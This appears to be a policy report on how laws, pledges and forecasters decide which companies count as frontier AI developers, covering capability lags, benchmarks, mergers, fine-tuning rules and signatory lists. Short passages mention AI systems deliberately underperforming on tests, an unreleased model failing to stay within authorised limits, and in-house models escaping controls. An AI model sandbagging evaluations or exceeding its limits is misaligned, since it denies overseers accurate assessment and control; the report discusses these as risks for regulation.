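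On September 5, six months after the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, the bar rose to 158.55 and the six-month group shrank from five developers to two. Google, Moonshot and Alibaba dropped out, although none of their models had changed.

A rule that allows only a short lag most affects developers that release their weights. Epoch AI's publication list, *Our latest work*, includes a May 2026 finding that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones. A three-month rule would therefore exclude even the leading open developers most of the time, while a six-month rule would usually include them. Other open developers are further behind; DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about six months behind when it came out. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023.

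According to Brundage and colleagues, Meta, Mistral and xAI have also been less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic about letting outsiders test their models. An audit rule that covered only developers a short time behind the leaders would exempt the companies that most need outside pressure to accept testing, which is a good reason to allow a longer lag.

### How long a lab keeps its status

A lab that stops releasing better models eventually loses its frontier status. If the rule allows a lag of *L* months, and a model comes out *d* months after the leader passed its score, the model keeps its status for *L* − *d* months. Grok 4.6 came out in August 2026, about 6.2 months after the leader passed its score, so it would qualify for about 5.8 months under a one-year rule. Under the same rule, a model that leads at release would qualify until a year after a rival overtakes it.

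Among the models Epoch scored, Mistral's best stayed within a year of the leader from July 2024 until September 12, 2025. By then a year had passed since OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which scored higher than Mistral Medium 3, Mistral's best model at the time. Mistral's next model in the table came out in April 2026 and scored 4.5 points below the best score from a year earlier.

Under a one-year rule, unlike a relative compute threshold, a new leader does not raise the bar until a year later, so developers know roughly where the bar will be for the next 12 months. The bar reaches 156.2 on February 5, 2027, 158.6 in March, 161.7 in April and 167 in September. If xAI, DeepSeek and Meta released nothing after August 2026, all three would lose their status on February 5.

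Meta's score has probably risen with the release of Muse Wonder in October 2026. The leading score has risen too. Globaia, which charts Epoch's index, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November, near the top of the range of about 165 to 175 that Epoch's trend line predicted for late that month. The one-year bar at the end of November was only 153, the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so the rule covered models up to 21 points behind the leader. The three-month bar was about 162 and was due to rise to 167 on December 3, three months after Astra's release.

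The lead changes hands too often to be a useful definition. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's lead as the longest on record, and by the September scores it lasted from March 2023 to February 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex led for four weeks in early 2026, and its two successors for about seven weeks each. A literal reading of "match or exceed" would have required a new list of frontier developers almost every time the lead changed.

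Status can also lapse while a lab is training its best model. Google failed the three-month test in early September, but by November its Gemini 4 Carbon was leading a different index, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 then overtook it. A safety rule with a short lag would have released Google from its duties when they were most important. Under California's law, a frontier developer's status appears never to lapse, which is the opposite fault. A one-year lag, or a minimum period for which a lab keeps its status after qualifying, is a better compromise.

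### Why the ranking depends on the measure

The comparisons so far use only Epoch's index, and another measure can rank the same companies differently. On the leaderboard site Arena, users compare answers without knowing which models wrote them and pick the one they prefer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* gives several developers' best positions in Arena's text ranking on July 7, 2026. The table compares these with their positions on Epoch's index, using September 1 scores and only models released by July 7.

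| Developer | Position on Epoch's index | Position in Arena's text ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 10 |
| Google | 12 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 38 |

The two lists don't cover exactly the same models, so the positions are not strictly comparable, but OpenAI was well ahead of Google on the tests and behind it among users. A rule covering any developer with a model in the top ten would have included Google under one list but not the other. Users may prefer a clear and pleasant answer, while a model scores well on Epoch's index by solving hard problems. Arena would therefore be a sensible measure for a forecast about which chatbot people will choose, but not for a law about dangerous abilities.

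Individual benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, and OpenAI's Astra scored 41.4%. On the programming test FrontierSWE, Astra scored 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 61.2%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces this problem, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks and their weights.

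A score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the task to a model, gives it tools and manages its memory. In December 2025, Epoch found that the harness and the company hosting the model affected benchmark results more than anything except the model itself. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, are an extreme case. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, got that score with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI, but got 62.7% with its standard harness.

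On either score, Astra was far ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had 30.2%. The harness changed only the size of the lead, which matters for any rule that measures distance from the leader. There is a case for using the higher figure under Brundage and colleagues' definition, because it covers systems and the harness is part of the system. If the aim is to compare the models themselves, every model should have the same harness.

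Contamination is harder to detect. If a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data, the model can do well by remembering them. Even without contamination, other developers may distrust a test to which a rival has special access. Vellum, which sells software for building AI applications, reports Epoch's disclosure that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest section, against 87.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The disclosure doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a regulator who relied on this test alone would have trouble defending the result to Anthropic.

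A developer can also train a model to do well on popular tests without memorising any answers. Epoch has some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively. If so, their real lag is longer than four months, and DeepSeek's score would be weaker evidence that it is within a year of the leader.

Developers publish many of the available scores themselves. Epoch found in September 2025 that developers had accurately reported recent models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The greater risk is that they publish only their good results. Epoch reduces this risk by running its own tests and by using independent leaderboards, which publish a model's score whether it is good or bad.

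An unchanged model can later get a different score. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra 53 on its Intelligence Index in September, tied with Fable 5.1, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* later listed the same model at 57. Subtracting Astra's September score from Fable 5.2's November score of 65 would therefore misstate Anthropic's lead.

Such changes are a particular problem for a time-lag rule, because the regulator needs old and new models on the same scale. Globaia stopped using the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026 because the index's fifth version had re-scored only the newest models, leaving no reliable way to find the best score from a year earlier. Epoch recalculates every score when it adds models or benchmarks, which keeps the scale consistent but can move old scores by a few points.

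### New laboratories without a frontier model

Capability tests reveal little about a start-up that has billions of dollars and no competitive model. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when six such companies will first have a frontier model. FutureSearch sells forecasting, so its published forecasts also serve as advertising. It counted a model as frontier if it ranked in the top five on a recognised index. If a lab released nothing, credible reporting and independent experts would have to establish that it had such a model.

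| Laboratory | Founder | Money raised | Median date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | about $8 billion | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin | about $4.6 billion | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | over $2 billion | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | $1.1 billion | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
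| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean | first round not closed | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | about $1 billion | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

The ranges, which appear to run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, are so wide that the order of the first three labs means little. The forecasts are more informative about what a lab can achieve with money alone. FutureSearch expects even the best-equipped of the six to have about 0.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2028, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI's main building programme is heading towards.

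The late dates also reflect a demanding definition. On Epoch's table of September 1, Anthropic and OpenAI had made all five top models, so Google would have failed a top-five test as well. If each developer were counted only once, the top five would also have included Moonshot, Google and Alibaba. A top-five rule has five places however close the competition is, whereas a time-lag rule covers every developer within the allowed lag.

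The two rules give very different results for Thinking Machines, which released Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in July 2026. FutureSearch reports that Inkling entered the Artificial Analysis index in thirteenth place. On Epoch's index, Inkling scored 148.7 and Inkling-Small 150.2, which put both within a year of the leader at release. Inkling fell more than a year behind after about three weeks, on August 7, and Inkling-Small after 12 weeks, on October 7. Thinking Machines was therefore a frontier developer in the summer of 2026 by the definition that Brundage and colleagues use, but by FutureSearch's definition it will probably not have a frontier model until about 2032.

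Reflection, which Nvidia was set to buy, is further behind the best available models. Its first model, Beam 1.0, came out in October 2026 and scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, when the fifth-place score was 54.

Some of these companies might succeed without their success showing up on the usual benchmarks. LeCun doesn't think language models can lead to human-level AI, and AMI Labs is working on systems that learn a model of the world, which a leaderboard of text tests can't measure properly. Silver's company, Ineffable, wants its systems to learn from their own experience instead of human data. FutureSearch acknowledges that its late date for Ineffable partly reflects how long the company will take to produce something a leaderboard can measure.

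Leaving out all six is probably right for a forecast about which company will build the most capable model next year, but it is riskier for a law meant to give a government early warning. FutureSearch gives Safe Superintelligence about a 10% chance of having a frontier model by November 2027, and a capability test would cover the company only after it had one and outsiders had found out. A test of research spending or training compute could cover it while it was still building the model.

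### Is capability the right thing to test?

The main argument for a capability test is that people usually have capability in mind when they call a lab important. The test also needs no adjustment when training becomes cheaper, and anyone with access to a model can apply it, even if the model's training compute is secret.

The main argument against this criterion is that a developer can't be sure how capable a model is until it has tested it. Small trial runs help predict this, but not perfectly. Ravindran and colleagues describe a dispute over whether some abilities appear suddenly as models grow or only seem to because of how researchers measure them. If they appear suddenly, small runs can't always show what a larger model will be able to do. A company could then train a model, use it internally for months and learn only afterwards that the law covered it.

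Developers also have reasons to raise or lower their models' test results. A start-up looking for investors may train for the tests to appear close to the leader. A company that wants to avoid audits could make its model do worse in an official test than in ordinary use. Brundage and colleagues add that future AI systems may become more likely to underperform deliberately without their developers' direction. A developer could also restrict access so that outsiders have too few results to judge a model. Epoch, for example, needs at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score.

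If a legislature wrote Epoch's index into law, a private research group's technical decisions would have legal force. On December 11, 2026, the one-year bar rose to 155.07. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was above it by 0.11 points and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 by 0.09, so a small recalculation could have changed whether such a law covered either model. A regulator could require a clear margin before changing a company's status, or use the index only to decide whose models to examine more closely.

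## Which organisation counts when models are modified, bought, shared or kept unreleased

To apply any of the criteria so far, people must know whose model, revenue or budget they are measuring. This is harder to determine when a larger company absorbs a lab, when one developer retrains another's model, or when a lab does not release its best model.

### Parents, subsidiaries and mergers

Google DeepMind is a fairly easy case. Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain team in 2023. People call Google DeepMind a lab, but Google makes the formal commitments. For example, the newsletter item *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) lists Google among the 29 signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The American state laws count affiliates' revenue, so the total is the same whether officials treat the developer as Google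 DeepMind, Google or Alphabet. Officials still have to choose which of the three must file statements and pay fines.

xAI's identity has changed much faster. Musk founded it in 2023, and it bought the social network X in 2025. SpaceX acquired it on February 2, 2026, in an exchange of shares that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* (2026). In May, Musk wrote that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company", as Republic World's *Musk Says xAI Will Be Dissolved as Separate Company* reports. SpaceX listed its shares in June, and in July xAI's account on X announced the new name SpaceXAI, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

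Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI's revenue as scant compared with SpaceX's. If a law classified labs only by their owners' accounts, the merger could have moved xAI into a higher tier without any change to its models.

The merger may have made less difference under California's law, because two companies under the same control are affiliates even if neither owns the other. The law's definition, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, adds up what a developer "together with its affiliates" earned in the previous calendar year. If Musk controlled both companies in 2025, SpaceX's revenue already counted towards xAI's total. If he didn't, it is unclear whether SpaceX's 2025 sales would count as soon as it bought xAI, or whether officials would start with its 2026 sales, which would affect xAI's status only in 2027.

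Sales between affiliates also complicate the revenue count. Bloomberg Government reports that much of xAI's revenue came from Musk's other businesses. Suppose a lab has $300 million in revenue, including $200 million from a sister company that has $250 million in sales to outside customers. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $550 million, which is above California's threshold. Group accounts normally leave out internal sales, which would reduce the total to $350 million.

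A merger can also make it unclear who has to keep an earlier promise. If a lab signs a pledge and then becomes a subsidiary, the lab is still bound, but its new parent hasn't signed anything. If the parent dissolves the lab, the name on the pledge no longer belongs to any company. In an ordinary American merger, the surviving company takes over the other's legal liabilities, but a voluntary pledge may not create any. A change of name alone doesn't settle who is bound. When xAI became SpaceXAI, The Free Press Journal noted that the new logo had not yet appeared in regulatory filings.

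Investors are harder to classify than parent companies because they can have influence without full control. The lowest of the three levels of control in British merger law is "material influence", which, according to the law firm Weil, generally means the ability to influence a company's commercial policy. In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted that Microsoft's partnership with Mistral did not give it even this much influence, and the CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) records that the deal did not qualify for investigation. A revenue test based on material influence would therefore not have added Microsoft's revenue to Mistral's, though it might have added other investors' revenue to that of the labs they backed.

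### A lab whose staff leave

A company can survive after losing most of what made it a major lab. In March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired several employees of Inflection, a start-up developing a personal AI assistant. They included chief executive Mustafa Suleyman, chief scientist Karén Simonyan, and several top engineers and researchers, according to ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff*. City AM's *CMA clears Microsoft and Inflection AI partnership after merger ruling* reports that the arrangements also included a licensing deal. Inflection remained a separate company.

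A list that named Inflection would still have included it after its researchers left. A test based on past training would also have kept it if any of its models had been large enough, and a one-year capability rule could have kept it until its last good model fell too far behind. Microsoft would not have become the developer of Inflection's models merely by licensing them. It would not have met a training test through the new team until that team trained a model, so these criteria could have missed the group that was about to build the next one.

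In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA treated the hiring and the associated arrangements as a possible merger. It concluded that Microsoft had acquired some of Inflection's assets and that this fell within merger law, but it cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition.

Forecasters could borrow the approach in that ruling, although it doesn't decide who counts as an AI developer. For a question about Inflection, they could have counted any company that hired most of its researchers within a year as its successor. They would then have had to define "researcher" and find out where they all went, which is easier for a team of 50 than for one of 5,000.

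### When one firm modifies another's model

Many developers start from a model someone else trained, because adjusting existing weights costs much less than training from scratch. The EU's AI Act assigns its duties to the "provider", meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider.

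The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines aren't binding, but they set out how it intends to enforce the EU AI Act. Under them, a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

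The Commission chose a share rather than a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same text takes more compute. A fixed threshold could catch a minor change to a very large model and miss a major change to a small one.

If the firm doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

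The model in the earlier example has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A third of that compute, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, is enough to train all the model's parameters on another 5 trillion tokens. The table shows what happens when a second firm trains the model further.

| Tokens used by the second firm | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the original | Provider if it knows the original figure | Provider if it can't know or estimate it |
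|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 0.7% | No | No |
| 2 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 13% | No | Yes |
| 6 trillion | 1.44 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes | Yes |

For any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the fallback is lower than a third of the model's actual training compute, so the second firm can become a provider using less compute if the original developer keeps that figure secret. The gap can be much larger for a model just below 10^25 FLOP. For example, a third of 9 × 10^24 is 3 × 10^24, about 90 times the fallback for a model without systemic risk.

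A firm that modified Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, and couldn't estimate the original training compute would reach the lower fallback threshold after training on about 45 billion tokens. If the model were classified as having systemic risk, the threshold would be a hundred times higher, at about 4.5 trillion tokens, but the duties would be heavier.

If the original model has no systemic risk, the new provider documents only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the new provider must notify the Commission and carry out the extra duties for such models.

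A modification can also push a model over the European systemic-risk threshold, because the compute used to train the original weights counts towards the new total. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a firm that trained it further with 8 × 10^24 would bring the total to 1.13 × 10^25, which is above the threshold even though neither company would have used that much by itself.

When a developer modifies its own model, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model, so it would treat DeepSeek's R1 as a later stage of V3.

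The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach one-third of the original model's training compute, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. A more immediate weakness is that the test can miss the removal of a model's safeguards, which can take very little compute. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the general rule could still cover a small change that greatly increased systemic risk. But in its FAQ, the Commission says modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed one-third, which gives firms reason to expect that smaller changes won't count.

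California considered a different approach in 2024. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an early version of SB 1047 would eventually have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with more compute than a threshold set by a new state body. The bill also defined "post-training modification" to include removing safeguards and giving a model access to tools.

SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations but is unclear about who is responsible when two companies share the work. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and company B, an independent company, trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the modified model appears to be a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used 10^26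 operations, so on a literal reading neither would be a frontier developer.

Officials could avoid this by counting A's compute as B's, since B started from A's model. But a hobbyist could then count as a frontier developer for slightly adjusting a model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) advises companies that substantially modify large models, or work with their developers, to prioritise compliance with SB 53.

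European law would probably leave A responsible in this example. A's original model is far above 10^25 FLOP, and B's modification took only 22% as much compute as the original. If A had sold the model in the EU, A would have the duties for models with systemic risk, and B would not normally become a provider.

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are products built around models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company whose changes make a system high-risk may become its new provider. Even if the original provider never intended its product for a high-risk use, it may then have to help the new provider comply.

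### Hosting a model or owning the computers

A cloud company that only sells access to other developers' models is generally not considered the developer of those models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer remains the provider if it uploads its model to somebody else's online repository, and usually also if it supplies the model to a company that builds it into a product. New York's law also excludes companies that only host models. Microsoft, Google and Amazon can still count because of models they train themselves.

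The European rule depends more on whose name the model is released under than on who trained it. If a bank pays a contractor to train a general-purpose model and releases it under its own name, the bank is the provider. California's definition refers to the person who trained the model, which suggests the contractor, although a bank that directed the work might find it harder to argue that it did not train the model. For a model built by a consortium, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider.

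A company can become a provider without training anything or ordering a model. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids anyone to use its model in the EU, but another firm builds the model into a product for European customers, the Commission would treat that second firm as the provider.

Cloud services make it harder to tell who has modified a model. A customer can supply the examples for fine-tuning while the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. That would often favour treating the developer as the modifier, even if the customer chose the data and paid for the computing power.

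The company that owns the computers may not be the one that trains models on them. Republic World reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, originally built for xAI's work. If those chips performed like H100s, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 9 to 27 days. That run would count as Anthropic's under a test based on training compute, but as SpaceX's under one based on hardware ownership. The trader on Manifold who treated xAI's computing cluster as evidence that it was a major lab was assuming that the same company owned the chips and trained models on them.

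### Training, release and internal use

Rules also differ in when they begin to apply. California's law applies from the start of a large enough training run, so it covers a model before anyone can use it, but it also covers runs that fail or that the developer abandons.

The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run, and the estimate alone can trigger the duty to notify. But the EU AI Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and its definition of covered models excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before being placed on the market. A developer may therefore have to notify the Commission before training begins if it plans to release the model, but may have nothing to notify if it never plans to.

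The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market, even if customers never receive it, when it is used for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that a bank built for itself and used to decide on European customers' loan applications could qualify. An unreleased model that a lab uses to help design its next one is a less clear case, because that work may not be essential to any product the lab currently sells.

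A criterion based only on released models would have excluded OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, though OpenAI would still have counted because of its other models. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

The EU AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk may apply to the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra, depending on how OpenAI made it. If OpenAI further trained the model behind GPT-6 Astra, the Commission would treat both as stages of one model, and the duty would apply to GPT-6.1 Astra if GPT-6 Astra was already on the EU market. If GPT-6.1 Astra came from a new pre-training run, it would be a separate model, and the Act might not treat it as being on the market.

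In California, a large frontier developer that delays a model's release can postpone its transparency report but not its other duties. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights. The definition of catastrophic risk also includes risks from developing, storing and using a model, as well as deploying it. If GPT-6.1 was above 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have had to manage these risks even if it never sold the model.

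Outsiders can apply a release test more easily because a launch is public and has a date. Forecasters can usually settle whether a company released a model, but they may never learn whether it started a large training run or used the resulting model internally. However, if a safety law's most demanding duties begin only at release, a developer can postpone them by keeping its strongest model in-house, where the model might still escape its controls or help build a more powerful successor.

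*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. The Commission would probably talk to the company first. According to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected these to intensify after August.

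Safe Superintelligence may stay outside a release test for years. Its only planned product is a safe superintelligence, so the test might not cover the company until it has built one. Under the AI Act, it could train a very capable model for research without being a provider. It has no customers, so it can't be using a model to provide them with an essential service. It could become a provider, though, if it used a model in a way that affected the rights of people in the EU, for example to screen job applicants there.

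Even then, the maximum fine would be small. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With no turnover, Safe Superintelligence would face at most €15 million, roughly 0.2% of what it has raised. If a company with €10 billion in annual turnover bought the lab and became the provider of its models, the maximum would rise to €300 million.

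## Signatory lists, industry bodies and selection by governments

Safety pledges and industry bodies provide ready-made lists of companies. Whether those companies can reasonably be treated as the major labs depends on how they came to be listed.

### How a company gets onto a list

For many well-known pledges, a government invited the companies it wanted and announced the ones that agreed to the terms. Organisers seldom publish whom they approached, so readers usually can't tell whether a company missing from the list declined or was never invited.

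Some pledges are open to any developer. Signing one shows only that the company expected some benefit, which may be greatest for a small firm that wants to be listed alongside Google. Membership in an industry body with an entry test is better evidence that a developer is a major lab, because somebody has checked each member. But a company outside the body may have failed the test, never applied, or not wanted to pay the fees.

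A critic can grade companies without their consent, so a company can't stay off the list by refusing to sign. Inclusion shows that the critic thinks the company is important, so the list's reliability depends on the critic's judgement.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies that it had brought to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, which brought the total to 16.

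The second group was much more varied than the first. Adobe makes design software, Palantir sells data analysis to governments and businesses, and Scale AI was best known for preparing other developers' training data. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for the September group, says that companies' responsibilities differ with their roles in developing AI. The pledge was therefore for the wider industry, and signing it was not meant to show that a company trained leading models.

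Signing also required little of some companies. The July commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company that never trained such a model had little to do under those parts.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments assembled the next important list for their AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names 16 signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.

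Each company promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models and to state which risks it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its own thresholds.

The announcement describes the 16 as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". It also quotes Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, as saying that "the major AI companies around the globe" agree on basic standards. The announcement gives no criteria for "most significant" or "major", and it doesn't name any company that the governments approached without success.

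Geography probably influenced the choice. Nine of the 16 companies were American. South Korea, a host of the summit, had two (Naver and Samsung), as did Abu Dhabi (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). Canada, France and China had one each. About half of the companies had already made pledges at the first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* calls that earlier list "Western-centric", and the British government's announcement describes the new one as an expansion of it. A government that wants to show worldwide support has good reason to include the Technology Innovation Institute, even if the institute's models are far behind the best.

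The commitments cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but a company could sign without having such a model. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that most signatories don't employ people who work on evaluating dangerous capabilities or on scalable alignment (methods for keeping AI systems under control as they become more capable). These companies could still publish a framework, but the post says outsiders probably wouldn't notice if it were basically meaningless.

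The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined the list on February 7, 2025, shortly before the next summit, in Paris. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. The list then had twenty companies, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek was not on it, although its R1 model had drawn worldwide attention weeks before.

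The signatories had promised to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks which ones did in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, it listed frameworks from 12 signatories, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance. 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published no framework, so signing was weak evidence even that a company would keep its commitments.

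### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a separate set of AI safety commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body with government backing, organised the commitments, which include testing models for risks before release and maintaining teams responsible for safety.

DeepSeek is not on the White House or Seoul lists, but it made a safety pledge to a Chinese organisation. That organisation's list has the same limits as the Western ones, since a company's signature doesn't show how advanced its models are, and American and European developers could not be expected to sign.

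### The European code

By contrast, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is open to any provider of a general-purpose model. Independent experts drafted the code, which gives signatories a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The Commission published the first 26 signatories in August 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also much smaller companies, such as the French start-up Pleias, and an Italian telecoms operator, Fastweb. By 2026 there were 29 signatories. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which most of the small providers didn't have.

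xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and has to show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta's duties under the Act are the same either way. An open list thus produced something the invitation-only lists did not, which was a public refusal, and Meta is a clear example of an important developer whose absence says nothing about its importance.

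xAI has signed one of the code's three chapters, so a rule that counts "signatories of the code" would need to specify whether signing one chapter is enough.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* identifies them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Under the one-page accord, developers should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for all of this. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties or timetable.

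Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, was largely responsible for the text. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg came up with the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. He discussed it with Huang and sent round a draft before a lunch at the White House, and Huang helped win the other guests' support. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the wording.

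Nvidia would have failed a one-year capability test at the time, but it was the main supplier of chips to the other signatories, and its chief executive had helped to arrange the agreement. These ties may explain its inclusion better than its models do.

The reasons some guests didn't sign are just as unclear. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and two executives from Palantir all attended the lunch. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the European code. They may have disagreed with the accord, needed legal review, or decided that the text was for other companies.

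An accord signed by executives also may not make clear whom it binds. Musk signed for xAI, which by then belonged to SpaceX, so it is unclear whether the promises extend to SpaceX's other AI work. Huang appears to have lost his job soon afterwards. By mid-November, according to a headline in Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*, Nvidia employees were petitioning for his reinstatement. A new chief executive could more easily set aside his predecessor's voluntary pledge than a law, which would bind Nvidia whoever ran it.

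### Industry bodies

The Frontier Model Forum has published its requirements for membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's announcements. Its *Membership* page listed the same six companies in June 2025, and its announcements up to February 2026 mention no other new members.

An applicant must meet three conditions:

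- It must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- It must acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks, publish guidelines for assessing and reducing them, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders.
- It must take part in the Forum's work and help to fund it for at least three years.

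The capability condition has become easier to meet since 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's founding announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, defined frontier models as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Taken literally, that definition excluded every existing model. The Forum's *Our mission* explains that the current 12-month definition is deliberately broader than the state of the art, so that more companies can contribute.

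The founding announcement also required members to develop and deploy frontier models, whereas the current criteria require them to be able to develop such models or deploy them at scale. The difference matters for cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which train models but also sell access to other developers' models. Under the current wording, selling that access might be enough to qualify.

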